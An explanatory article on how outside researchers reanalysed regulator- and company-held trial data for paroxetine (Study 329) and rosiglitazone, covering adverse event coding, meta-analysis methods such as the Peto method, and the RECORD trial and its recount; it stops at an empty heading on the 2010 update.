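# Independent reanalyses of regulator-held drug trial data that contradicted published summaries

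## What does a regulator see that the reader of a journal paper does not?

Before a company can sell a new medicine, it has to persuade a government regulator that the medicine works and that its harms are acceptable. Most of the evidence comes from randomised trials, which randomly assign participants to the drug or a comparison treatment, often an inert placebo. The company usually pays for these trials and keeps the records. It sends regulators a long report on each trial, while doctors and patients get a journal paper of about ten pages or, for some trials, nothing.

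Between 2007 and 2015, outside researchers obtained parts of the longer record for three well-known drugs and reached conclusions that the published papers had not. The drugs were rosiglitazone (Avandia), a diabetes treatment from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK); oseltamivir (Tamiflu), Roche's influenza drug; and paroxetine (Paxil), a GSK antidepressant that the company had tested on adolescents in a trial known as Study 329. The researchers searched existing records for information missing from the journal papers and ran no new trials.

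Following a single adverse event shows how that happens. An adverse event is any harmful or unwanted change in a participant during a trial, whether or not the drug caused it. Study 329 is a good example because Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues traced its adverse events almost all the way back to the clinic in *Restoring Study 329* (2015).

### From the clinic to the study report

A 15-year-old in the paroxetine group of Study 329 might tell her psychiatrist at a weekly visit that she has been thinking about suicide. Investigators had instructions to ask an open question, such as whether she had felt different in any way since the last assessment, so the record depends first on what she volunteers. The psychiatrist, who does not know which treatment she is taking, describes the event in ordinary words on her case report form, which the clinic fills in for each participant. The form also has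 room for the event's severity, whether the drug might have caused it, and what the clinic did about it. The company collects the forms. For the study's 275 participants, they totaled about 77,000 pages, or about 280 pages each.

Company staff then transfer the forms into a dataset with one set of entries per participant (individual participant data), and the event can be lost at this step. Le Noury and colleagues compared 93 of the forms with the company's listings. For paroxetine patients, the forms contained 159 adverse events and the listings 136; for placebo patients, the figures were 77 and 67. They had mostly chosen forms from people who left the trial early, so the rate of loss may differ for other participants. Their check was also incomplete, because at least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms.

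If the event is transferred, the company then translates the investigator's description into a term from a coding dictionary, which is a fixed list of terms. Investigators describe the same thing in different words, so someone has to group "sore throat" with "throat pain" before counting either. SmithKline Beecham, which ran Study 329 and later became part of GSK, used its own dictionary and coded the girl's suicidal thoughts as "emotional lability" and aggression as "hostility". The reanalysts used MedDRA, the international dictionary that regulators now favour, which has a term for suicidal ideation. The trial's plan had not named a dictionary, so neither choice violated it.

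Measurements of benefit go through similar handling. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System (TRS)* (Zarin and Tse, 2016) gives the example of a cancer trial that measures the change in tumour size after three months. Somebody must pick a scanning method, decide how to turn an image into a volume, deal with unreadable scans, and choose between reporting the average change and the share of tumours that shrank by some amount. The plan settles a few of these choices beforehand and experts make others as they go, but a reader of the final average cannot tell which choices were planned.

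The company uses the dataset to write the clinical study report, its full account of the trial for regulators. The common template is *Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (1995), from ICH, a body in which regulators and drug makers from Europe, Japan and the United States agree on technical rules. A report on that template includes the trial's plan, a blank case report form, the statistical methods and a listing of every participant's adverse events, with the investigator's original term beside the dictionary term. It also includes a short narrative of each death and other serious event. The template has a place for the completed case report forms of participants who died, had a serious event or withdrew because of any adverse event, but it is vague about the other participants' forms. Only the United States asks for the complete participant listings.

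When our patient leaves the trial, the report will contain a paragraph about her if the clinic and the company record her reason as an adverse event, but not if they record it as "lack of efficacy". Le Noury and colleagues found patients in Study 329 who had significant adverse events but no such paragraph, because their reason for leaving was recorded as lack of efficacy.

The clinical study reports for oseltamivir averaged about 1,300 pages, and the archivists of UCSF's *Cochrane Review: Neuraminidase Inhibitors Collection* estimate that a typical study report is about 100 times as long as a journal paper. Even so, the completed case report forms, which record each patient's data, are usually missing. *Does access to clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency reduce reporting biases?* reports that the documents received on 17 trials of anaemia drugs, with a median length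 of 1,825 pages, included no completed case report forms.

### From the regulator to the reader

The regulator's staff read the study report and write their own review. They can ask the company for appendices that it did not send, and they need not accept its conclusions. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) describes two conflicting conclusions drawn from the same early trials of Tamiflu. A pooled analysis supported by Roche concluded that the drug reduced the complications of influenza. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that this had not been shown and made Roche say so on the label. The FDA posts many of its reviews online, but getting other documents from it can take months or years.

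"Regulator-held" is a slightly misleading name for the data in these disputes. Regulators did hold trial data on all three drugs, but outsiders got much of what they used from the companies, under legal or public pressure. GSK posted trial results online after a lawsuit and opened the Study 329 case report forms after negotiation, while Roche handed over part of its reports after a public promise. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) did not have the full study reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them, as Doshi and colleagues learned.

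Anyone can read the next document, the entry in a public trial register such as ClinicalTrials.gov. A sponsor creates the entry before the trial starts and later adds results in fixed fields that leave no room for interpretation. According to Zarin and Tse, who worked on that register, the sponsor must report at least a result for every outcome planned in advance and a count of all serious adverse events. These are summary-level data, meaning totals for each group. Our patient is now counted in a total under the dictionary's term for her event, which is included among the serious events only if her psychiatrist judged it to be serious.

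Register entries are tidier than journal papers but only slightly more complete. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* compares documents from 268 trials in German drug assessments on 12 items needed to judge a trial, such as how the investigators randomised participants and what adverse events occurred. Study reports had complete information on 90% of the items, register entries on 51% and journal papers on 46%.

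The journal paper is written last, and its authors again select what to report. The 2001 paper on Study 329, by Martin Keller and colleagues, left out adverse events that affected fewer than 5% of patients. It had no psychiatric category and listed psychiatric events under "nervous system" with headache and dizziness, which are common on any treatment. Those two symptoms made up 50 of the 65 nervous system events on placebo and 54 of the 115 on paroxetine. Without them, 15 events remain on placebo and 61 on paroxetine, a much wider gap than the one in print.

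| Source of the count | Adverse events, paroxetine (93 patients) | Adverse events, placebo (87 patients) | Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, paroxetine | The same, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal paper, 2001 | 265 | 207 | 5 | 1 |
| Clinical study report | 338 | 277 | 7 | 1 |
| Reanalysis by Le Noury and colleagues | 481 | 330 | 11 | 2 |

The totals need careful reading because the reanalysts included events from the weeks when patients were tapering off their pills, which the company had apparently assigned to a later phase of the trial. They also acknowledge that other reviewers could classify three of the suicidal cases differently. Counts rose in both groups. Patients on paroxetine had 1.2 times as many adverse events per person as those on placebo in the paper, and 1.4 times as many in the reanalysis. The overall burden relative to placebo therefore changed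 modestly, and the important change was in which events a reader could recognise.

Study 329 is not unusual in this respect. Le Noury and colleagues cite an examination of 142 studies of six psychiatric drugs in which the journal articles left out 94 of the 151 deaths reported in the trial summaries.

### The terms of the argument

The disputes over all three drugs turn on a handful of statistical ideas, which invented numbers make easier to follow.

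The protocol is the plan that a sponsor fixes before a trial starts, and a prespecified outcome is a result that the protocol commits the sponsor to measure and test. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If a sponsor tests 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, on average one will be statistically significant, and the probability that at least one will be is 64%. Without a prespecified outcome, the sponsor could choose among them afterwards and would, more often than not, have a significant result to report. The Study 329 protocol had two primary and six secondary outcomes, but the study report included comparisons on 28 outcomes.

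The intention-to-treat population consists of all participants, analysed in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, whatever happened afterwards. Suppose 100 people start a drug, 20 quit because it makes them ill, and 48 of the remaining 80 recover. The recovery rate is 60% among those who finished, but 48% among everyone who started, assuming that none of the quitters recovered. If 50 of 100 people on placebo recover, the drug looks better than placebo only when the quitters are left out. In practice researchers use the term a little loosely. Study 329's "intention to treat" group included only people who had at least one dose and one later assessment, which left 271 of the 275 participants.

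As an example of harms, 30 of 1,000 people on a drug have a heart attack in a hypothetical trial, compared with 20 of 1,000 on placebo.

- The **risk difference** is 3% minus 2%, or one percentage point.
- The **number needed to treat** is one divided by the risk difference: 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. If the drug prevented heart attacks, 100 people would have to take it for one of them to benefit. Here it goes the other way, with one extra heart attack for every 100 people treated, and researchers often speak of the number needed to harm.
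- The **odds ratio** divides the odds of the event in one group by the odds in the other: 30/970 divided by 20/980, which is 1.52. A value of 1 means no difference. An odds ratio of 1.52 sounds alarming and a risk difference of one point sounds small, though both come from the same 50 heart attacks.
- The **95% confidence interval** expresses how far chance could have moved the estimate. Statisticians build it so that, over many repeated trials, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. For this odds ratio it runs from 0.85 to 2.69. Because the range includes 1, the trial cannot rule out that the drug makes no difference.

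A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials statistically. If four trials each produced exactly the counts above, none would be conclusive alone. Pooling them would still give an odds ratio of 1.52, but the interval would narrow to between 1.14 and 2.02 and no longer include 1. A harm can therefore be fairly clear in the combined data even when no individual paper shows it. For the same reason, a pooled result depends heavily on which trials the analyst can find.

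### Reanalysis, replication and three ways to contradict a paper

A reanalysis is a new analysis of the records of a completed study, whereas a replication runs the study again with new participants. The literature does not always keep the terms separate. ICH, for instance, wants enough participant data in a study report "to allow replication of the critical analyses", which is reanalysis by these definitions. Reanalysts can catch a lost entry, a misleading label or a departure from the study's plan. They cannot recover an event that no one recorded, or add participants to a small trial such as Study 329, in which 93 adolescents took paroxetine.

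In 2013, Doshi, Dickersin and colleagues called on sponsors to repair the trial record, and distinguished unpublished trials from misreported ones. Misreporting covers two different faults, changing an outcome and relabelling an event, and the evidence for each is in a different document.

When a trial goes unpublished, the literature can mislead even if every published paper is accurate. A doctor who could read only one of the four invented trials above would find no clear sign of harm. Identifying missing trials requires a list of all trials, which a register provides. Zarin and Tse point out that releasing participant data only for published trials would not solve the problem of missing ones. Missing trials mattered most for rosiglitazone, where unpublished results were critical to uncovering the evidence of harm.

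A sponsor can also change an outcome after the fact. In Study 329, the company reported only four outcomes as significant, and none of them appears in any version of the protocol. The study report attributes them to an analysis plan from about two months before anyone learned which treatment each patient had received. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never got it. Readers can spot this kind of change without patient records by comparing the paper with the protocol or a dated register entry. The underlying numbers can still be sound, as they were here on benefit, where the reanalysts' calculations matched those in the study report.

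Relabelling is the hardest to detect, because the totals still add up and the event is still in the table under a name that a parent or doctor would not think to look for. Zarin and Tse argue that only the most detailed records expose it, and that most data-sharing proposals would release only datasets the company has already coded. They are right that coded datasets can hide relabelling, but they overstate what the case report forms added in Study 329 by crediting them with the discovery. The reanalysts found their 481 adverse events and 11 suicidal patients in the clinical study report, in an appendix that printed the investigators' own words next to the company's terms. The case report forms they checked added 23 more events in the paroxetine group.

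## How did outsiders find a heart risk in the rosiglitazone trials?

Of the three reanalyses, the rosiglitazone reanalysis used the least detailed data. Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, worked from summary-level data that anyone could read online and never saw individual patients' records.

Rosiglitazone lowers blood sugar by making the body respond better to insulin. The FDA approved it in May 1999 because trials had shown that it reduced blood glucose and glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months. Doctors care about these measures mainly because high blood sugar is associated with later blindness, kidney failure and heart disease. Nissen and Wolski (2007) pointed out in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* that lowering blood sugar reliably protects small blood vessels, such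 as those in the eyes and kidneys, but that its effect on heart attacks had been unpredictable. Cardiovascular disease causes more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes, and the early trials of rosiglitazone were too small to show whether the drug made such deaths more or less likely. According to the drug's label, LDL cholesterol rose by an average of 18.6% in 26 weeks at the 8 mg daily dose, which gave some grounds for worry.

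The data that Nissen and Wolski needed became public because of a lawsuit over a different drug. In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York, sued GSK for withholding unfavourable trials of paroxetine in children and adolescents. GSK settled that August, paying $2.5 million and agreeing to post summaries of its trials online. This made it the first major drug maker to agree to disclose all its studies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies*. The agreement covered trials completed after 27 December 2000, as well as older ones "likely to be material to a physician's medical judgment", in the words of the consent order quoted in the Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure*. The clause on older trials mattered because rosiglitazone was approved in 1999, so the trials done before its approval predated the cutoff.

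GSK started with rosiglitazone. Within a week of the settlement, it was ready to post results from 65 trials of the drug, which 30 employees had spent a month assembling, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*.

### Forty-two trials

Nissen first asked GSK for patient-level data. The company would provide it only if a GSK statistician did the analysis, and he refused, according to the Senate Committee on Finance's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010). He and Wolski instead searched GSK's register, the FDA's website and the published literature, and found 116 potentially relevant trials. They kept the 48 that had a randomised comparison group not taking rosiglitazone, treated all groups for a similar time, and lasted more than 24 weeks. In six of these, nobody had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular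 causes, so 42 went into the meta-analysis.

| Where Nissen and Wolski found the trials | Trials | Published in a journal | Patients on rosiglitazone | Patients in comparison groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA documents from the 1999 approval | 5 | 4 | 1,967 | 793 |
| GSK register | 35 | 9 | 9,502 | 5,961 |
| DREAM, a large trial in people at risk of diabetes | 1 | 1 | 2,635 | 2,634 |
| ADOPT, a large trial in newly diagnosed patients | 1 | 1 | 1,456 | 2,895 |
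| Total | 42 | 15 | 15,560 | 12,283 |

A doctor who read every relevant journal would have missed 27 of the 42 trials. When a journal paper and the register disagreed about a trial, Nissen and Wolski used the register.

Nearly all of these trials were designed to study something other than the heart, usually blood sugar, and investigators recorded heart attacks as adverse events. Nissen and Wolski copied the counts from the adverse event tables. They found 86 heart attacks and 39 cardiovascular deaths among patients on rosiglitazone, against 72 and 22 in the comparison groups. The pooled odds ratio for heart attack was 1.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.98. For cardiovascular death it was 1.64, with an interval from 0.98 to 2.74 and a P value of 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Deaths from any cause were slightly more common on rosiglitazone, with an odds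 ratio of 1.18 and an interval from 0.89 to 1.55.

### The Peto method

Most of the 42 trials had very few heart attacks, and calculating an ordinary odds ratio can require dividing by zero when one group has none. Nissen and Wolski used the Peto method, which avoids this problem by comparing the number of events on the drug with the number expected if the drug made no difference.

Suppose a trial has n₁ patients on the drug and n₀ in the comparison group, N in total, and that d of them have a heart attack. If the drug has no effect, the heart attacks should fall on the two groups in proportion to their size, so the expected number on the drug is

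E = d × n₁ ÷ N

The observed number, O, will differ from E by chance even if the drug is harmless. The variance measures by how much:

V = d × (N − d) × n₁ × n₀ ÷ [N² × (N − 1)]

The analyst calculates O − E and V for each trial, then adds up each one across trials. The natural logarithm of the pooled odds ratio is the summed O − E divided by the summed V, and its standard error is one divided by the square root of the summed V.

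In an invented trial, 200 patients take rosiglitazone and 100 take placebo, and three patients, all on rosiglitazone, have a heart attack. The expected number of heart attacks on the drug is 3 × 200 ÷ 300 = 2, so O − E = 1. The variance is 3 × 297 × 200 × 100 ÷ (300² × 299), or 0.66. On its own, this trial would give a log odds ratio of 1 ÷ 0.66 = 1.51, or an odds ratio of about 4.5. The 95% interval would run from 0.4 to 50, which is too wide to show whether the drug raises or lowers the risk. In a meta-analysis, the trial adds 1 to the running total of O − E and 0.66 to the running total of the variance.

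If nobody in the trial has a heart attack, d is zero, and so are E, O − E and V. The trial then adds nothing to either total, however many patients it had.

Running the method backwards from the published interval gives a summed variance of about 36 and a summed O − E of about 13 for heart attacks. That means 86 patients on rosiglitazone had heart attacks when about 73 would have been expected, an excess of 13 in a group of more than 15,000. If three of those 86 events, in trials with groups of equal size, had turned out not to be heart attacks, the P value would have risen above 0.05. Psaty and Furberg (2007) also noted in *Rosiglitazone and Cardiovascular Risk*, the editorial that accompanied the paper, that a few events either way might have changed the findings.

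### Why the simple totals point the other way

Adding up the columns gives a slightly lower heart attack rate for patients on rosiglitazone than for the other patients. The totals are 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 among 12,283 others (0.59%), for an odds ratio of 0.94. GlaxoSmithKline's *Cardiovascular Safety of Rosiglitazone* (2007), a briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers, printed both percentages next to the odds ratio of 1.43 and did not explain the discrepancy.

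Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, showed where it comes from. Simpson's paradox is the reversal of a pattern that holds within groups when someone merges the groups. Two invented trials are enough to produce it:

| | Heart attacks on the drug | Heart attacks in the comparison group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trial | 6 of 2,000 (0.3%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) | 1.50 |
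| Long trial | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 30 of 2,000 (1.5%) | 1.34 |
| Both trials added together | 26 of 3,000 (0.9%) | 32 of 3,000 (1.1%) | 0.81 |
| Both trials combined by the Peto method | | | 1.37 |

The drug does worse in both trials. It looks better in the totals only because most of the people taking it were in the short trial, where few people on any treatment had time to have a heart attack.

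Many of the rosiglitazone trials in the register were short and had more patients on the drug than off it, partly because Nissen and Wolski merged the groups when a trial tested several doses or combinations. ADOPT followed its patients for a median of four years and had two comparison groups for its one rosiglitazone group. It supplied 24% of all the comparison patients in the meta-analysis but only 9% of those on rosiglitazone. Adding up the patients in each group across trials therefore compares rosiglitazone patients from six-month trials with comparison patients from a four-year trial. Randomisation doesn't prevent this problem, because it makes groups comparable only within a trial.

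Of the 158 heart attacks among the 27,843 patients, 86 occurred on rosiglitazone. If all the patients had been in one big trial, about 88 would have been expected on the drug, so 86 would have been unremarkable. Calculated trial by trial, the expected number is about 73. The trial-by-trial calculation is the right one, so the pooled odds ratio of 0.94 is no evidence that the drug was safe. Pooling trials rarely reverses the direction of an effect in this way. Rücker and Schumacher checked 157 other meta-analyses and found nine reversals, none involving a statistically significant effect.

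### The statistical objections

Critics had better arguments than the simple totals. The one that attracted the most attention was that the analysis left out trials without events. This seems to discard evidence in the drug's favor, since thousands of people took rosiglitazone in those trials and had no heart attack.

Whether it is a mistake to leave out trials with no events depends on the question. A trial of 200 people in which nobody has a heart attack is compatible with a drug that halves the risk and with one that doubles it, so it provides almost no information about an odds ratio. It does help show that the absolute risk over a few months is small. In *Rosiglitazone*, Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) went back to GSK's register and found 12 eligible trials with no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, compared with the six that Nissen and Wolski had reported. They combined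 all 54 trials using the risk difference, which can include trials without events. The estimates still suggested harm but were no longer statistically significant (P = 0.06 for heart attacks and 0.16 for cardiovascular deaths).

That method has its own drawback, which is that adding short trials can shrink the average even if the drug's effect is unchanged. If rosiglitazone multiplied everyone's risk by the same factor, the difference in percentage points would be tiny in a six-month trial and larger in a four-year one. Nissen and Wolski answered the objection by including the trials without events in an updated meta-analysis in 2010, which found a similar hazard (Medical Xpress, 2010).

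Other critics kept the odds ratio but combined the trials' results differently. One reanalysis used several variants of the Mantel-Haenszel method, an older and more common technique, and produced odds ratios for heart attack between 1.26 and 1.36, most of them not significant. In a Cedars-Sinai statement, *Re-Analysis of Controversial Meta-Analysis Says Writing Off Rosiglitazone May Be Premature*, Diamond and Kaul, two physicians who testified to the FDA's advisers in July 2007, argued that "only when different methods give us the same answers should we be confident". That rule assumes the methods are equally good, and here they were not. Friedrich and colleagues cite simulations in which the common versions of the Mantel-Haenszel method understate an effect when events are this rare. When they tried versions designed to reduce this bias, along with exact and Bayesian methods, they got results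 close to the Peto estimate.

Friedrich and colleagues also noted that some trials compared rosiglitazone with another diabetes drug, and that some rosiglitazone groups took additional drugs that the comparison group did not. A difference in heart attacks could then reflect the other drugs. Metformin, for instance, may protect the heart, so comparing rosiglitazone with it could make rosiglitazone look worse than it is. They therefore dropped seven trials, and parts of three more, to keep only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference. The estimated risks rose, and both became significant, with P values of 0.01 for heart attack and 0.03 for cardiovascular death. Even the risk difference for heart attack just reached significance, at 0.21 percentage points, or one extra heart attack for every 476 people treated, although the interval was very wide, from 244 to 10,000.

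Critics also objected to the fixed-effect model, which assumes that the drug multiplies the odds by the same factor in every trial and that only chance makes the results differ. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary and usually gives a wider interval. Nissen and Wolski chose the fixed-effect model after a test found no sign of variation between trials, but Psaty and Furberg observed that with so few events the test had little chance of finding any. The choice made little difference here, because Friedrich and colleagues also estimated the variation at zero, in which case the two models give the same answer. A fairer criticism is that the data could not show whether the risk differed between, say, newly diagnosed patients and people already on insulin.

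The lack of timing information is harder to dismiss. An odds ratio is based on how many patients had a heart attack, regardless of when. Nissen and Wolski considered this acceptable because every trial planned to treat its groups for the same length of time. But patients can drop out at different rates. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials that the FDA received. In 66% of them, the dropout rate was higher among comparison patients than among rosiglitazone patients. If investigators stopped recording events when a patient left, they followed the rosiglitazone patients for longer and would have seen more heart attacks among them even if the drug had no effect on heart attack risk. Correcting for this requires the date on which each patient had an event or left the trial, which the register did not give.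 The same gap prevented Nissen and Wolski from counting patients who had a heart attack *or* died, because they could not tell whether the same person was included in both totals.

They also could not tell what had counted as a heart attack. In most large heart trials, a committee that does not know who took which drug reviews every suspected event. Of the 42 trials, only DREAM described such a review. Psaty and Furberg thought that errors in classifying events would generally pull the odds ratio towards 1, which is right if investigators made mistakes equally often in both groups. Missed and false heart attacks would then make a real difference look smaller, not create one. But with an excess of only 13 events, chance misclassifications could still have shifted the result in either direction.

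The choice of method could easily move the P value to either side of 0.05, but reasonable methods rarely moved the estimate below 1. Adding interim results from RECORD, a large GSK trial designed to study cardiovascular outcomes, left the odds ratio for heart attack at 1.35 but lowered the odds ratio for cardiovascular death to 1.08. The 2007 data therefore gave moderate evidence of extra heart attacks and weak evidence of extra deaths. Psaty and Furberg considered this enough to make the reason for prescribing the drug "unclear", because nobody had shown that it benefited patients' health beyond improving laboratory measures of blood sugar.

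### What GSK and the FDA already knew

Before Nissen and Wolski pooled these trials, GSK had done so twice, using patient-level data that it would not release to Nissen on his terms.

GSK's first analysis was ready in September 2005, according to its head of research's testimony to a House of Representatives committee, *Statement of Moncef Slaoui* (Slaoui, 2007). It covered 37 trials. Among 6,976 patients on rosiglitazone, 2.24% had an ischaemic event (a problem caused by poor blood supply to the heart), compared with 1.71% of 4,610 other patients. GSK put the excess risk at 29%. It sent preliminary results to the FDA in October 2005.

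Slaoui testified that this excess was not statistically significant, while the Senate staff wrote that it was. The percentages correspond to about 156 and 79 patients, which gives an odds ratio of 1.31 and a 95% interval whose lower bound is almost exactly 1.00. Small differences in method could determine whether the result is significant, so neither statement is very informative.

GSK began a second analysis in January 2006, adding five newly completed trials to make 42. Nissen and Wolski's analysis also had 42 trials, but this is a coincidence, and the two sets only partly overlap. This time GSK's result was statistically significant. Ischaemic events occurred in 171 of 8,604 patients on rosiglitazone (1.99%) and in 85 of 5,633 other patients (1.51%). The hazard ratio, which resembles an odds ratio but accounts for when events occurred, was 1.31, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to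 1.70. GSK's staff reviewed the results in March 2006, told the FDA in early May, and formally submitted them on 4 August with a proposal to add them to the drug's label. The FDA had still not ruled on the proposal in July 2007.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2005 | GSK's first pooled analysis finds a 29% excess of ischaemic events |
| October 2005 | GSK sends preliminary results to the FDA |
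| March 2006 | GSK reviews its second pooled analysis, with a 31% excess |
| May 2006 | GSK tells the FDA about the second analysis |
| 4 August 2006 | GSK formally submits it and proposes a label change |
| 21 May 2007 | Nissen and Wolski publish, and the FDA issues a safety alert the same day |

The FDA's commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, explained the delay to the same House committee in June 2007. GSK had submitted the pooled analysis together with an observational study of 33,363 patients in an insurance database. In that study, the rate of hospital admission for heart attacks and procedures to reopen blocked arteries was 1.75 per 100 patients a year on rosiglitazone and 1.76 on other treatments. The FDA considered the evidence inconsistent and feared that a warning would lead patients to stop their diabetes treatment, so it started its own reanalysis before saying anything.

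The FDA also doubted GSK's method. The company had merged patients from different trials into treatment groups without keeping each trial's randomised comparison intact, which von Eschenbach said could make the results biased and impossible to interpret. Simple totals of Nissen and Wolski's data are misleading for the same reason, so his caution about the number was reasonable. But randomised trials normally carry more weight than insurance records, because doctors choose who gets which drug in ordinary practice. The FDA could have published both results and stated its reservations. In April 2006 it had added a warning to the label about extra heart attacks and chest pain in a single trial of 224 patients with heart failure, even though that difference was not significant.

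GSK's specialists found little wrong with Nissen and Wolski's paper. The company saw it early because one of the journal's reviewers, a GSK consultant, faxed it the confidential manuscript the day after submission. A GSK statistician reanalysed the data with a different method and concluded that there was "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings as presented", according to documents obtained by the Senate Committee on Finance. Slaoui wrote to colleagues on 8 May that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all found comparable increases in risk, from 30% to 43%. Colin Dollery, a senior consultant to the company, wrote the next day that "the numbers are the numbers". When the paper came out two weeks later, GSK said it strongly disagreed with the conclusions, and in June Slaoui told Congress that the data showed no increase in the risk of heart attack.

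The agreement between the three analyses is weaker evidence than the emails suggest, because they drew on many of the same trials and GSK's counted angina and other heart complaints as well as heart attacks. Slaoui could also cite ADOPT, DREAM and the interim results of RECORD, none of which had found a significant increase by itself. In its reply to the Senate report, GSK objected that the staff had left out the final results of those trials and ignored the company's extensive contacts with the FDA. The dated submissions support GSK on those contacts, and they also show that the FDA had known of a possible excess risk for 19 months when Nissen and Wolski made it public.

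## Did later and more detailed data confirm the rosiglitazone finding?

When Nissen and Wolski published in 2007, GSK's large heart trial, RECORD, was still under way. According to *Thiazolidinediones*, a 2019 review of this class of drugs, European regulators had asked for the trial in 2000, the year they approved rosiglitazone.

### The RECORD trial

RECORD enrolled 4,447 people whose diabetes was poorly controlled on metformin or a sulfonylurea, two older kinds of diabetes pill. Investigators randomly assigned 2,220 to add rosiglitazone and 2,227 to take the two older drugs together. The trial was open-label, so patients and doctors knew who was taking what. Home, Pocock and colleagues (2009) published the results, covering an average of 5.5 years of follow-up, in *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy*.

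The primary outcome was hospital admission or death from cardiovascular causes. RECORD was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a treatment is worse than its comparator by more than a margin fixed in advance. Rosiglitazone would be judged non-inferior if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio was below 1.20. It met this criterion, with a hazard ratio of 0.99 and an upper limit of 1.16. The primary outcome occurred in 321 patients in the rosiglitazone group and 323 in the comparison group.

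Heart failure led to hospital admission or death in 61 patients taking rosiglitazone and 29 in the comparison group, a hazard ratio of 2.10 (1.35 to 3.27). For heart attacks, the counts were 64 and 56, and the hazard ratio was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63). That interval includes both no effect and the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had estimated. Home and colleagues called the heart attack data "inconclusive", in a passage quoted by Prescribing Advice for GPs (2009), and Nissen told Medical Economics that he agreed.

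RECORD was too small to reliably detect a 43% increase in heart attacks. *The Blow Up*, a review of the controversy, points out that the trial's designers had expected 11% of patients to have a primary event each year, but only about 2.5% did. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 245 heart attacks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 43% increase. RECORD had 120, which gave it about a 50% chance.

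Differences in statin use can't have masked much of rosiglitazone's harm, although some critics suspected that they had. Statins prevent heart attacks, and by the end of the trial 55.2% of the rosiglitazone group were taking one, compared with 46.0% of the other group. If statins cut heart attacks by about a quarter, this gap of nine percentage points would lower the hazard ratio by only 2% or 3%.

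The more serious criticism concerned how events had been counted. Thomas Marciniak, a medical team leader at the FDA, reviewed 549 case report forms from 56 RECORD sites and found a major problem in one out of four, according to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*. Healio (2010) reported that he told the FDA's advisers in July 2010 that biased mishandling of events pointed to more heart attacks than GSK had reported. In a note added that month to their *Diabetes RECORD Trial Summary*, Regier and Jensen (2009) cite press reports that the trial's tally omitted serious heart problems in at least a dozen rosiglitazone patients. If these were twelve heart attacks, and none were missing from the other group, the count would have been 76 against 56 and the hazard ratio about 1.36.

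GSK rejected one part of the criticism, saying it had never removed "silent" heart attacks from the data because the trial had not set out to count them. Marciniak's colleagues were also divided. Pink Sheet's *FDA's Marciniak vs. Unger* (2010) attributed the split partly to different views of how much data analysis the agency's reviewers should do themselves.

### The recount

The FDA required GSK to commission a recount, and the company hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes the method. A computer program searched the trial database for possible deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and staff read the case report forms for events the program had missed. This produced 2,911 suspected events, of which 2,210 went to physicians after duplicates and false leads were removed.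 Two physicians judged each event independently, without knowing the patient's treatment, and a larger group settled disagreements.

Duke's physicians found 11 heart attacks that the original committee had not reported, five on rosiglitazone and six in the other group, and rejected three that it had reported. The total rose from 64 to 68 on rosiglitazone and from 56 to 60 in the other group, and the hazard ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.13. The two committees differed on the cause of 52 of the 251 deaths that both had judged, mostly because Duke's physicians more often called a poorly documented death "unknown", which the analysis plan counted as cardiovascular. Cardiovascular deaths therefore rose from 131 to 184, with increases in both groups, and remained slightly lower on rosiglitazone.

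The recount is good evidence against Marciniak's charge that someone had processed the reported events in rosiglitazone's favour, but much weaker evidence about events that were never reported. An investigator who knew a patient was on rosiglitazone could have been quicker or slower to report chest pain, and a committee cannot judge events missing from the file. Duke tried to fill the gaps by going back to the clinics, but many research teams had disbanded, and the effort added only 328 person-years of follow-up to about 25,500. The physicians thought they had enough information for 78% of the heart attacks and fewer than half of the deaths.

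Many patients had also stopped taking their study drugs. Of the 299 deaths in the recount, 172 came more than 30 days after the patient's last dose, so RECORD is a weaker test of whether rosiglitazone causes deaths than its size suggests.

The recount was also less independent than it sounds. GSK paid for it, and three members of RECORD's steering committee co-wrote the paper. One of them, Michel Komajda, had chaired the committee whose decisions Duke was checking, although he did not judge events in the recount. Duke Health's press release (2013) was headlined "Re-Analysis of Diabetes Drug Finds No Higher Heart Attack Risk", but the paper reports that an increase of around 60% remains possible.

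At an FDA meeting in June 2013, agency reviewer Preston Dunnmon called the recount "well conceived, well executed, and comprehensive", but Marciniak still rejected it, according to MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*. Journal Watch (2013) noted that both sides accepted that an open-label trial could never give definitive reassurance.

### The 2010 update

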